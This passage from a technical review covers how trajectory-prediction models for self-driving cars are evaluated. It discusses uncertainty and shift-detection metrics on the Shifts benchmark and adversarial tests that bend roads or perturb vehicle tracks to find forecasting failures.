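The tests so far score only the forecast. A planner would also benefit from a warning when the forecast may be unreliable, because the car could then slow down, leave more room or call a remote operator. Wang and colleagues consider detecting a shift, judging its severity and falling back when necessary to be part of safe deployment. Because no training set covers every street in every kind of weather, *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) gives the warning the same importance as the forecast and scores both together.

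### The Shifts vehicle dataset

The Shifts benchmark has separate parts for weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion. Self-driving cars of the Russian company Yandex recorded the 600,000 scenes in the vehicle part, covering six places, three seasons, three times of day and four kinds of weather. Each scene lasts ten seconds, with five steps per second. The model sees the first five seconds and predicts the next five. For each vehicle, it gives up to five paths with confidence values that sum to one, plus a single uncertainty score for the whole forecast.

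Malinin and colleagues define a "canonical" split by place and weather.

| Part | Places | Weather | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Moscow | dry | 388,406 |
| Development, familiar | Moscow | dry | 27,036 |
| Development, shifted | Skolkovo, Innopolis, Modiin | dry, rain or snow | 9,569 |
| Evaluation, familiar | Moscow | dry | 26,865 |
| Evaluation, shifted | Tel Aviv, Ann Arbor | dry, rain, sleet or snow | 9,939 |

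All of these scenes come from one company's fleet and perception software, which avoids much of the trouble with formats and labelling that comes with testing across datasets. But the label "shifted" covers both a dry street in Tel Aviv and a snowy one in Ann Arbor, so a result for all the shifted scenes combined can't separate the effect of place from that of weather. The shift is also milder in the development set than in the evaluation set, since about three quarters of the shifted development scenes come from two Russian towns, Skolkovo and Innopolis. Warnings tuned on the development scenes may therefore work less well on the evaluation scenes.

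### Error-retention curves and R-AUC

Suppose a person who always knows the right answer can take over some of the forecasts. A model with a useful uncertainty score would hand over its worst forecasts first, so the average error would fall quickly. The error-retention curve measures how quickly it falls:

1. Calculate the model's error for every forecast.
2. Sort the forecasts from most to least uncertain, using the model's own scores.
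3. Replace them with the recorded paths in that order, so that each replaced forecast has an error of zero.
4. After each replacement, plot the average error over *all* scenes against the share of forecasts retained.

R-AUC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. The following example has four scenes with one forecast each.

| Scene | Error (m) | Uncertainty | Order of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
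| A | 8 | 0.6 | second |
| B | 3 | 0.9 | first |
| C | 2 | 0.1 | fourth |
| D | 1 | 0.3 | third |

With all four forecasts retained, the average error is 14/4 = 3.5 m. Replacing B leaves 11/4 = 2.75 m, replacing A leaves 3/4 = 0.75 m, replacing D leaves 2/4 = 0.5 m, and replacing C leaves zero. Joining these points with straight lines gives

R-AUC = 0.25 × (3.5/2 + 2.75 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0/2) = 1.44.

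If the model had ranked A as more uncertain than B, and C as more uncertain than D, the order would have been perfect and R-AUC would have been 1.06. If the scores carried no information, the expected mean error would fall in a straight line from 3.5 m to zero, giving an R-AUC of 1.75. The model's ranking achieved (1.75 − 1.44) / (1.75 − 1.06), or about 45%, of the possible improvement over uninformative scores.

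R-AUC also depends on how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose a second model has half the error in every scene but assigns its uncertainty scores at random. Its expected R-AUC is 0.875, which is better than the first model would get even with a perfect ranking. That may suit someone who wants the best combined system, but a lower R-AUC doesn't show that a model has become better at recognizing its own mistakes.

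Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that this curve can depend more on accuracy than on the quality of the ranking, so they add a second measure, the F1 score. They count a forecast as acceptable if its error is below a set limit, and treat the forecasts the model is most certain about as accepted. F1 combines the share of accepted forecasts that are acceptable with the share of acceptable forecasts that are accepted. A few very large errors affect F1 less than they affect the curve, but F1 still depends on accuracy.

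### The error behind the main score

For vehicles, the main version of R-AUC uses an error called corrected negative log-likelihood, or cNLL:

cNLL = −ln Σ_d c_d Πₜ N(yₜ; sₜ(d), 1) − T ln 2π.

Here c_d is the confidence in path *d*, yₜ is the recorded position at step *t*, and sₜ(d) is the predicted position. N is the height of a two-dimensional bell curve centred on sₜ(d), with a standard deviation of 1 m. The last term shifts the scale so that a perfect forecast scores zero.

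If a model gives a single path with full confidence, cNLL is half the sum of the squared distances. Over 25 steps, a constant error of 1 m gives a penalty of 12.5 and a constant error of 4 m gives 200, so a few bad misses can dominate the average. A perfect path with a confidence of only 0.1 gives a penalty of just 2.3, so a model scores much better if it includes the right option among its paths, even with low confidence.

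Malinin and colleagues introduced cNLL because of a flaw in the confidence-weighted average displacement error (weighted ADE). Suppose a car at a T-junction is equally likely to turn left or right. A path straight down the middle scores as well on weighted ADE as two correct turns with a confidence of 0.5 each, but the two turns score far better on cNLL.

### The baselines and the 2021 challenge

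The baselines use robust imitative planning (RIP), a method that Filos, Tigas and colleagues developed for choosing a car's own path (*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, 2020). RIP trains several copies of a model and measures how much they agree. Malinin and colleagues built it from two kinds of network. Behavioral cloning (BC) is a simple recurrent model, and the deep imitative model (DIM) represents more complicated distributions of paths. The table shows results for ensembles of five models on the evaluation scenes.

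| Measure | BC | DIM |
|---|---|---|
| minADE, familiar scenes (m) | 0.777 | 0.728 |
| minADE, shifted scenes (m) | 1.014 | 0.918 |
| cNLL, all scenes | 65.20 | 56.73 |
| R-AUC with cNLL | 10.57 | 15.16 |

The error rose on shifted scenes by 31% for BC and 26% for DIM. DIM has the lower error overall but the higher R-AUC, so BC's uncertainty scores must have been better at identifying bad forecasts, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

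*3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge* (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021) lists the final results of the 2021 public competition. The ratio in the fourth column is calculated from those results.

| Entry | R-AUC | cNLL | R-AUC divided by cNLL | minADE (m) | Weighted ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.572 | 65.147 | 0.162 | 0.824 | 1.082 |
| First place (SBteam) | 2.571 | 15.676 | 0.164 | 0.526 | 1.850 |
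| Second place | 2.619 | 15.599 | 0.168 | 0.495 | 1.326 |
| Third place | 8.637 | 61.864 | 0.140 | 0.799 | 1.017 |

The winner cut both R-AUC and cNLL by 76%, so relative to its average error, its ranking removed mistakes no faster than the baseline's. Only the third entry improved the ratio of R-AUC to cNLL. This ratio is a rough guide because it also depends on how much of the error is concentrated in a few scenes, but it suggests that the winner won through better forecasts rather than better ranking. The winner also did much worse than the baseline on weighted ADE, which is consistent with how cNLL treats a correct path with low confidence.

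The second-place team, Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), used one network to forecast paths and another to estimate uncertainty in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*. The second network ends in a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty should grow as a scene moves away from the training data. When they gave the forecasting network a better decoder and kept the same uncertainty method, R-AUC fell from 2.942 to 2.619. They conclude that the model can detect out-of-distribution examples, but their evidence is R-AUC and a link between uncertainty and error, neither of which tests whether the model can distinguish scenes in Moscow from scenes in Tel Aviv.

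*Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (2022) later tried to improve the scores during training by adding a term to the loss for BC and DIM that pushes uncertainty to rise and fall with the error.

### AUROC for shift detection

A more direct test of shift detection mixes familiar and shifted scenes and checks whether the shifted ones score higher. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%. For example, if two shifted scenes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three familiar ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the shifted scene scores higher in five of the six pairs, and AUROC is 83%.

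The RIP baselines scored between 50.9% and 52.8% on the evaluation scenes. Their uncertainty scores helped identify bad forecasts but did little to detect scenes with new locations or weather. Malinin and colleagues suggest that traffic may be so unpredictable everywhere that uncertainty is high even in familiar scenes.

In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) instead fitted a Gaussian mixture to the encoder's embeddings of the training scenes. They gave a high unfamiliarity score to any new scene whose embedding fell in a sparsely populated region. This raised AUROC to 56.8%.

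### Forecasting the Past

The largest reported gain came in 2026, when De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, reached 71.0%. Their idea is that an unfamiliar scene would require a larger adjustment to the network. The training procedure normally works out such adjustments from the forecast's error, but on the road nobody knows the error until the future has happened. De Vita and colleagues therefore have the network predict part of the history, which is already known:

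1. Split the vehicle's observed track into two halves. On Shifts, these have 12 and 13 steps.
2. Stretch the first half by interpolation to the 25 steps that the encoder expects, and stretch the second half to the length of a normal forecast.
3. Keep the trained encoder frozen and train a new decoder to predict the second half from the first. The original decoder still makes the real forecasts, so these don't change.
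4. At test time, predict the second half, compare it with what the vehicle did, and calculate the loss.
5. Calculate the gradient of that loss with respect to the numbers entering the new decoder's last layer. The gradient shows in which direction, and how steeply, the loss would change if those numbers changed. Its length is the score.

The experiment on Shifts reused the encoder from Wiederer and colleagues, so the rise from 56.8% to 71.0% comes from the new decoder and score. The loss itself gave only 51.0%, and the errors of two other networks that reconstruct all or part of the track were also little better than guessing. The choice of gradient also mattered. Taking it with respect to the encoder's output gave 60.2%, and taking it with respect to all parameters gave 58.7%.

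De Vita and colleagues argue that gradients contain richer information than the loss. More specifically, the gradient may depend heavily on the model's confidence. For a single bell curve with standard deviation σ and an error of *e*, the gradient with respect to the predicted position has size *e*/σ². An error of 0.1 m with σ = 0.1 m gives 10, and an error of 1 m with σ = 1 m gives 1, although both errors are typical for their σ. If vehicles in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor are more often slow or stationary, and the model is confident about such vehicles, the score could reflect the different mix of speeds even if no single scene is strange. Comparing only vehicles of similar speed would test this.

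An AUROC of 71% is also far too low for a usable alarm. If the scores for familiar and shifted scenes followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes would catch about 19% of shifted ones. With an AUROC of 56.8%, a threshold with the same false-alarm rate would catch about 8%.

In the second test, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast vehicles from the Argoverse training data and then tried to detect them. They compared their score with three standard outlier detection methods applied to the encoder's output.

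| Removed from training | Best of the three other methods | Forecasting the Past |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Fast vehicles | 70.8% | 79.2% |

These results are less solid than the ones on Shifts. The scores varied much more between runs, and the removed manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, although the method relies on unfamiliar scenes having larger gradients. De Vita and colleagues attribute this to unstable training after the removal of so much data (the speed cutoff was the median, so that version lost about half). If unfamiliar scenes get lower scores, an AUROC above 70% seems to require treating a low score as the sign of an unfamiliar scene. An evaluator can work out whether high or low scores signal unfamiliarity from labeled examples, which a car meeting a new kind of scene doesn't have.

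The third test used Highway, a simple driving simulator. De Vita and colleagues trained a driving policy for three tasks and trained the detector on 10,000 episodes without a collision. They then tested the detector on 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision, recording the score one second before impact.

| Task | Autoencoder | Masked autoencoder | Isolation forest | Forecasting the Past |
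|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Intersection | 64.3% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 96.1% |
| Roundabout | 85.1% | 85.8% | 91.1% | 95.8% |

Every method did well at the merge, but the gradient score did much better than the others at the intersection. It took 3 to 4 milliseconds to compute, fast enough for use while driving. However, half the test episodes ended in a collision, so the test understates the problem of false alarms when collisions are rare. If a detector caught 90% of coming collisions and raised a false alarm in 10% of safe episodes, 90% of its alarms would be correct in this test, but fewer than 1% would be correct if only one episode in 1,000 ended in a collision.

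### CARNOVEL and what a planner does with the warning

Filos and colleagues built an earlier benchmark, CARNOVEL, in the CARLA simulator to test both the model's warning and the car's response. They trained driving models in one simulated town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that are not right-angled, none of which the town contains. The *detection score* is the correlation between the model's uncertainty and its accidents or traffic violations. The *recovery score* is the share of new manoeuvres the car completes where models that ignore uncertainty fail.

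In RIP, each copy of the model estimates how likely an expert driver would be to follow a candidate path, and the variance of these estimates signals whether the scene is unfamiliar. The planner can choose the path with the highest average estimate or the one with the highest minimum estimate. The table gives the share of runs that reached the destination without a violation.

| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
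|---|---|---|---|
| DIM, one model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| RIP, highest rating counts | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| RIP, average rating counts | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| RIP, lowest rating counts | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

The second row is a control. It uses the same ensemble as the two rows below it but relies on whichever copy is most optimistic, and it does no better overall than a single model. The gain therefore comes from accounting for disagreement among the copies, not just from having more of them. Even the best version failed in 58% of the roundabout runs, and each column is based on only 40 to 70 runs.

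Filos and colleagues collected 50 crashes per method and looked at the uncertainty four seconds before each one. RIP's variance was a useful warning of a crash, but the likelihood from a single DIM was not. RIP's poor AUROC on Shifts doesn't contradict this, because Shifts tests whether uncertainty reveals a change of location, such as a drive through Ann Arbor, which need not make the model fail.

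### Unfamiliar scenes and bad forecasts are different things

Even a perfect shift detector can fail a planner in two ways. If a car makes a sudden U-turn at an ordinary junction on a dry Moscow street, the forecast can be badly wrong, but the detector gives no warning because the scene looks familiar. If a car drives straight along an empty, snowy road in Ann Arbor, the detector correctly flags the scene as unfamiliar, but the forecast can still be fine, and the planner then slows down unnecessarily.

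In the Shifts results, about 20% of the evaluated forecasts come from shifted scenes, judging by the averages for the familiar, shifted and combined sets. For the BC ensemble, those forecasts account for 29% of the total cNLL, and the other 71% comes from familiar scenes in dry Moscow. Suppose a detector with an AUROC of 100% handed over every shifted forecast first, in random order, and then the familiar ones. Its R-AUC would be about 29.6, only slightly better than the 32.6 expected from random scores. The actual ensemble scored 10.57, even though its AUROC was only 52.1%.

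The weather part of Shifts offers more evidence that the two tasks need different scores. For temperature, a measure of disagreement within an ensemble detected shifted data with an AUROC of 79.9%, compared with 66.0% for total variance, which also includes the noise the models predict. Total variance was slightly better at telling acceptable forecasts from unacceptable ones.

Wiederer and colleagues therefore use two modules. The mixture of bell curves flags new scenes, and a small network predicts the size of the forecast error. They advise caution when the network predicts a small error in a scene that the mixture flags as new. The network learned from familiar scenes, so its prediction may be unreliable in a new one.

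Neither module can foresee a U-turn that nothing in the history suggests, but the car can compare its earlier forecasts with what other vehicles then do. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) does this with CUSUM, a method that adds up evidence of unusually large errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Ordinary CUSUM assumes one normal pattern of errors, but the paper allows for several because errors vary with the kind of traffic. It reports that this raises AUROC from 0.87 to 0.93 for the forecasting model GRIP++.

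AUROC alone is not enough here because it does not measure the time spent waiting for errors. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also measures the delay before a real change triggers the alarm and the average time between false alarms. At ten checks per second, one false alarm per 1,000 checks is one every 100 seconds. Reducing that to one every ten hours would require an average of 360,000 checks between false alarms, and a threshold high enough to achieve this would also delay genuine warnings.

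## Altering roads and tracks to search for failures

Most of the tests so far use recorded scenes as they are or change them by a fixed rule, such as deleting every non-causal agent. An evaluator can also search for the change that most worsens a particular model's predictions, for example by trying many bends in a road until the model predicts that a car will drive off the road. Researchers call this an adversarial attack, even when the aim is only to find weaknesses.

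### Fixed changes and searches measure different things

Let e(X + Δ) be a model's error after a change Δ to scene X. A fixed perturbation chooses Δ by a rule that doesn't depend on the model. The average error over many scenes then estimates how much that kind of change typically matters. A search looks for

max e(X + Δ) over all Δ in C,

where C is the set of changes that the evaluator considers realistic. C is usually too large to check completely, so the worst change found gives only a lower bound on the worst error. It proves that a failure exists, but not how often a car would meet it. If the search finds nothing, a better one still might.

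Saadatnejad, Bahari and colleagues (2021), in *Are socially-aware trajectory prediction models really socially-aware?*, tried both approaches on pedestrian models. They shifted each of one person's observed positions by up to 0.2 m and left the neighbours' past tracks unchanged. The model failed if it then predicted that this person would come within 0.2 m of someone else. The table shows the results for the D-Pool model.

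| Change to the person's track | Average shift | Scenes with a predicted collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.3% |
| Random noise | 0.199 m | 17.6% |
| Search that pulls the person towards all neighbours at once | 0.179 m | 44.7% |
| Search aimed at the closest predicted encounter | 0.041 m | 84.8% |
| Search that also chooses which encounter to aim at | 0.042 m | 88.0% |

The random shifts were almost five times as large as those of the best search but caused a fifth as many collisions. Saadatnejad and colleagues chose the 0.2 m limit because good localization software makes average errors of that size. But such errors aren't selected to be in the worst direction, so the noise row better indicates their typical effect. The three searches used the same model and limit, so the differences between their results show how much the search method matters.

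Across six models, the best search raised the collision rate from 7–16% to 59–90%. Using collisions as the search objective does not require knowing the correct path, because people rarely walk into each other, whichever path they take.

To keep tracks realistic, the search limits only the size of each shift, so the altered track can be jerkier than real walking. When Saadatnejad and colleagues smoothed the tracks before giving them to D-Pool, the collision rate fell from 88.0% to 61.6%. A search that accounted for the smoothing raised it to 72.0%. Unnatural jitter therefore explains some of the failures, but not most of them.

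These figures come from changing the track of the person who then collides. In one example, changing only a third person's track also made two others collide, but there is no collision rate for that version. In another example, the search failed when it treated the neighbours' predicted paths as fixed, because the model's predictions changed so that the neighbours moved out of the way. D-Pool therefore takes other people into account, though not reliably.

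Saadatnejad and colleagues also trained D-Pool further on examples from their search, which cut its collision rate under shifts of up to 3 cm from 37.3% to 14.7%. Training on random noise reduced it only to 36.1%.

### Bending the road

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, changed the map instead. They moved each point of a scene sideways by an amount that depends on how far ahead of the vehicle it lies:

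(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − b)).

Here x is the distance ahead, y is the sideways position, and b is 5 m, so the road is unchanged until 5 m in front of the vehicle. The same formula moves all the agents, which keeps them in their lanes. The function f produces a single turn, two turns in opposite directions, or a ripple. In one of the paper's examples, f(x) is 0.002x³ for the first 10 m and a straight line after that. This shifts the road 2 m sideways by the end of the curve and leaves it at about 31° to its original direction.

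The search looks for the bend that puts the largest share of predicted points outside the drivable area. Scoring no longer requires the recorded path as the right answer, since a competent driver would stay on the road. The table gives the percentage of Argoverse scenes in which at least one predicted point was off the road.

| Model | Original | Single turn | Double turn | Ripple | Worst of the three |
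|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 |
| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| Lane-following controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LaneGCN's 66% is the share of scenes in which it failed at least once when Bahari and colleagues allowed 60 attempts per scene, not the chance that it fails on a given bend. If the attempts were independent, a 1.8% chance of failure on each would be enough to produce that figure. They aren't independent, because it is hard to cause a failure in some scenes, such as those with a stationary car, and sharp bends cause more failures than gentle ones. Results for weaker bends show more about when the model breaks down than the maximum alone. LaneGCN left the road in only 8% of scenes with bends a ninth as strong, and in 35% with bends a third as strong.

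Here too, the failure rate depends on the search method. The 66% comes from a brute-force search over a fixed list of bends. Three more sophisticated methods searched a continuous range, took longer and found failures in only 40% to 45% of scenes, so using them alone would have made LaneGCN seem considerably safer.

Different models seem to share these failures. On the bends where LaneGCN failed, DATF's predictions left the road in 82% of scenes and WIMP's in 61%, about the same as when the search targeted each model directly. Bahari and colleagues suggest that the models rely too much on the vehicle's past motion, which in most training scenes already shows where it is going. When a bend starts just ahead of the vehicle, past motion no longer shows this, and the model has to use the map. Further training on bent roads lowered LaneGCN's off-road rate from 66% to 46% without changing its average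 error on the original scenes. This result fits their explanation, which they present as a hypothesis.

### Could a car drive on the bent road?

Navarro and colleagues object that failures in tests with simulated adversarial agents may result from implausible motion rather than a weak model. The same objection applies to tests that bend the road if cars approach the bend too fast.

A car taking a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. At 15 m/s and a radius of 30 m, this is 225/30 = 7.5 m/s². Tyres with a friction coefficient of 0.7 can supply at most 0.7 × 9.81 = 6.9 m/s², so the car would slide. Keeping the recorded speed would therefore create an impossible scene.

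Bahari and colleagues avoid this by limiting the speed to

v_max = √(μgR),

where μ is the friction coefficient of 0.7, g is gravity, and R is the smallest radius anywhere on the new road. For a radius of 30 m the limit is 14.4 m/s, and if the car was going faster, they slow down its past track. In the example with 0.002x³, an originally straight road has a minimum radius of about 13 m, which limits the car to roughly 9 m/s.

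This rules out impossible speeds, but not unusual ones. A car at 14.4 m/s on the 30 m bend is using all its grip. A driver who preferred to stay below 3 m/s² would take the same bend at 9.5 m/s and would have slowed down before reaching it. A model may therefore reasonably predict from a fast approach that the car is not about to turn sharply.

Shifting the road sideways also makes it narrower. If the shift leaves a lane running at 31° to its old direction, the lane's width falls from 3.7 m to 3.2 m, so a slightly inaccurate path is more likely to leave the road.

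Bahari and colleagues checked realism in two ways. They ran the lane-following controller in the table, which uses a simple model of how a car steers, and it stayed on the road in almost every scene. They also looked at the scenes in which the recorded speed was above the limit. Without the limit, the controller left the road in 3% of these scenes and LaneGCN in 92%. With the limit, the rates were 1% and 85%, so impossible speeds were not the main reason for LaneGCN's failures. But because the controller stayed on the road in 97% of scenes even with excessive speeds, its success is weak evidence that a real car could do the same.

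In the second check, Bahari and colleagues searched for real roads like the generated ones. They took 20,000 map squares, each 200 m wide, from each of four places (New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico) and retrieved the ten closest matches for a generated scene. They measured similarity with LaneGCN's own map features, so a close match is a road that LaneGCN represents in a similar way. LaneGCN predicted off-road paths in some of the matching locations but not in others. The maps contain no recorded traffic, so the test can't show how drivers approach these bends. The examples are good evidence that such road shapes exist and that LaneGCN can fail on them, but they don't give a failure rate for real roads.

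### Small changes to a vehicle's past track

Another kind of search leaves the road unchanged and alters one vehicle's past track. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagined an attacker driving near a self-driving car. The attacker drives straight on, but with small, carefully chosen variations in position and speed that make the model predict something else, such as a lane change.

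By default, the search could move each past position by up to 1 m. A car 1.7 m wide in the middle of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m of space on either side, so it stays in its lane. The search also had to keep speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. Within these limits, it maximized the forecast's average error, its final error, or its deviation in one of four directions.

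Across ten combinations of models and datasets, average error rose by 167% and final error by 150%. In 62.2% of the attacks, the average deviation was more than half a lane width. In one simulated case, shifts of up to 0.5 m made a car alongside look as if it were changing lanes, and the planner braked at 12 m/s².

These errors are measured against the recorded future, which may no longer be the right answer once the track has been altered. A car that has drifted 1 m to the edge of its lane may well be about to change lanes, and a person watching might expect it to. Part of the increase in error could therefore be a sensible response to a misleading track. This explanation is less convincing for small shifts, which also caused large increases. On the Apolloscape dataset, average error rose by 239% with a 1 m limit and by 86% with a 0.2 m limit.

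The attack was also harder to sustain over several forecasts. A self-driving car makes a new forecast several times a second, so one bad forecast may do little harm. When the same track had to mislead every Apolloscape forecast for three seconds, 22% of deviations exceeded half a lane width, down from 53.6% for a single forecast.

High accuracy on normal tracks gave little protection against attack. Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three models on normal tracks in all three datasets, but under attack it did worse than a simpler model, FQA, on two of them. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones hardly affect it. Removing half or all of the surrounding agents did not clearly change the error under attack. This weakness therefore concerns how the model uses a vehicle's own track and is largely separate from the one that CausalAgents measures.

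### What happens with stricter vehicle limits

Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) argued in *AdvDO* that many of these altered tracks were impossible to drive because their limits came from the dataset's statistics. In nuScenes, the largest recorded acceleration is over 20 m/s², about twice what a top sports car can manage.

Figures like this can arise because the software estimates acceleration from a few slightly wrong positions. With positions p₁, p₂ and p₃ taken Δt apart, the estimate is

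a = (p₃ − 2p₂ + p₁) / Δt².

NuScenes records two positions per second, so Δt is 0.5 s. Moving only the middle position by 1 m changes the estimated acceleration by 2/0.25 = 8 m/s², more than the tyres in the earlier example could supply. Moving it by 0.2 m changes the estimate by 1.6 m/s², which a normal car can easily reach. So a limit on position alone isn't enough, and a limit on acceleration is only useful if the data used to calculate it are accurate.

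AdvDO first reconstructs a smooth, finely spaced track through the recorded positions. It then changes the acceleration and steering that produce this track, rather than the positions themselves. A *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the car as having one front and one rear wheel, turns the new controls into a path. Additional terms keep the path close to the original and away from other vehicles.

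Cao and colleagues compared this method with the search by Zhang and colleagues on 150 nuScenes scenes. The table gives average error in metres for models that use a map.

| Search | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ | Tracks that break the steering limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 | 10–12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrected limits | 1.88 | 1.93 | 0% |
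| AdvDO, current state fixed | 2.23 | 2.48 | 0% |
| AdvDO, current state free to change | 3.39 | 3.20 | 0% |

With corrected limits, the older search raised the error by only about 3%, which supports the objection that much of its original success came from impossible driving. But AdvDO raised the error by 70% to 85% with tracks that met the limits, so the models were not robust, and the older search had failed to find the harmful tracks.

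Much of AdvDO's effect depends on changing the vehicle's current position and motion, from which the forecast starts. With these fixed, the attack raised the error by 22% for AgentFormer and 32% for Trajectron++. Saadatnejad and colleagues similarly found that pedestrian models depend most on the last observed position. An error in that position affects the forecast more than an error one second earlier, so an evaluator should report the two separately.

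A track that a car can physically follow may still suggest a different manoeuvre. In a human study by Cao and colleagues, people judged only about 4% of AdvDO's tracks to break traffic rules. This makes the tracks believable as driving, but a legal swerve can still mean that the driver is about to turn. A more direct check would show people the original and altered tracks and ask where they expect the car to go. If their answers changed as much as the model's predictions, the model would not be at fault.

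*Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) combined training on attacked tracks with extra data augmentation. This improved results on attacked data by 46% but made results on ordinary data 3% worse.

*A survey on robustness in trajectory prediction for autonomous vehicles* (2024) identified 17 papers on the subject, most of which altered the input and measured displacement error. It warns that this error doesn't measure how an attack would affect the driving system.

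### Attacks on newer models, and guarantees against them

The models in these experiments date from 2022 or earlier, but more recent work suggests that the problem remains. *DTP-Attack* (2026) describes a search that needs only a model's decisions, such as whether it predicts a turn. With shifts of less than 0.45 m, the search changed the predicted intention in 41% to 81% of attempts. In a separate test, it made prediction errors 1.9 to 4.2 times as large.

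*STEP* (2025), a platform for comparing forecasting models, includes an adversarial test of FJMP, AutoBot, Wayformer and ADAPT. The first three lost less accuracy under attack when trained on Argoverse 2 than when trained on rounD, a smaller dataset of roundabouts. The paper suggests that more varied data made them more robust. But the versions trained on Argoverse 2 were also less accurate before the attack, which may explain the smaller drop. ADAPT didn't follow the pattern, so the data can't be the only factor.

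*Randomized smoothing* is a commonly proposed way to defend models. The model forecasts from many copies of a scene, each with different random noise added to the tracks, and the system combines the forecasts into one. A small, carefully chosen shift then has less influence because it is mixed with many random ones. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) reports that smoothing made several models more robust on various datasets without reducing their accuracy on ordinary scenes.

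Smoothing can also limit how bad the result could be, which a search for failures cannot do. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) calculates a *certified radius* for pedestrian models. No change to the input within this radius can push the forecast outside a stated bound. The guarantee applies to the smoothed system, not to the original model. It is useful only if the radius covers realistic tracking errors and the bound is tight enough for a planner. For example, a bound of 3 m would be too loose to determine which lane a car will be in.

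### Using tracks from a real perception system

The last kind of test uses ordinary perception errors rather than an attacker. In *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023) criticize the usual near-perfect input for leaving out errors from earlier steps such as detection and tracking. An evaluator can include these errors by replacing the dataset's cleaned tracks with the output of an actual detector and tracker, then measuring the forecast error as usual. The errors are realistic, at least for that tracker. Because the perturbation is fixed rather than chosen to exploit the model's weak points, the result estimates typical sensitivity.

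*Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) ran such a test with a widely used tracker. Models that rely on tracks performed worse, notably in crowded scenes with identity switches. In an identity switch, the tracker confuses two road users and joins the past of one to the present of the other, so a car may appear to jump sideways in the track given to the forecasting model.

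Real detection and tracking output mixes several kinds of error, so it doesn't show which one made the forecasts worse. *RealTraj* (2024) separates them by adding missed detections, position errors and identity switches to pedestrian data in increasing amounts. Existing models degraded substantially when detections were missing or wrong. The paper's own model, which takes individual detections rather than tracks as input, degraded much less.

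The most extreme version removes all of the tracker's identities, so the model's input no longer shows which detections belong to the same vehicle. *HiMAP* (2026) did this to QCNet on Argoverse 2, without retraining it. The final error for the best of six paths rose from 1.29 to 3.23 m, average error from 0.65 to 2.00 m, and miss rate from 16% to 52%. These figures show how much QCNet depends on identities, but a working tracker loses only some of them. The paper proposes a model that doesn't need identities as a fallback for when tracking fails.

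Another newer model, *SHARP* (2026), uses links that identify the same agent at successive moments, but it can also match agents by position. The paper reports that it still works well when some links are missing or wrong, so a model's design partly determines how much it relies on perfect tracking.

Many robustness tests imitate tracking errors with independent random noise at every time step. Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking*, argue that this is a poor imitation, because a tracker that places someone too far left now will probably do so again a moment later. They simulate such errors with an *Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process*, a random drift that keeps returning towards zero:

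n(t + Δt) = n(t) − θ n(t) Δt + σ √Δt ξ.

Here n is the position error, θ sets how quickly it returns to zero, σ sets the strength of the noise, and ξ is a new random number at each step.

Whether position errors are independent or correlated over time matters because models use positions to work out speed. Suppose a tracker records ten positions per second, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If the errors are independent, the speed calculated from two successive positions has a standard error of about 2.8 m/s. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error is only about 0.9 m/s. Independent noise therefore makes speeds look much more erratic than a real tracker would. It is also easier to remove by smoothing, whereas a lasting drift looks like real movement. A model could therefore fail a test with independent noise and do well with a real tracker, or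 the reverse.

Da Silva Martins and colleagues also give the model an estimate of how uncertain each position is. If the tracker rates two detections 1 m apart as equally likely, the model receives the midpoint with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, plus the uncertainty of the detections themselves. Forecasts were more accurate in tests with real trackers on two sets of pedestrian videos. The method doesn't cover missing detections or identity switches that have already happened.

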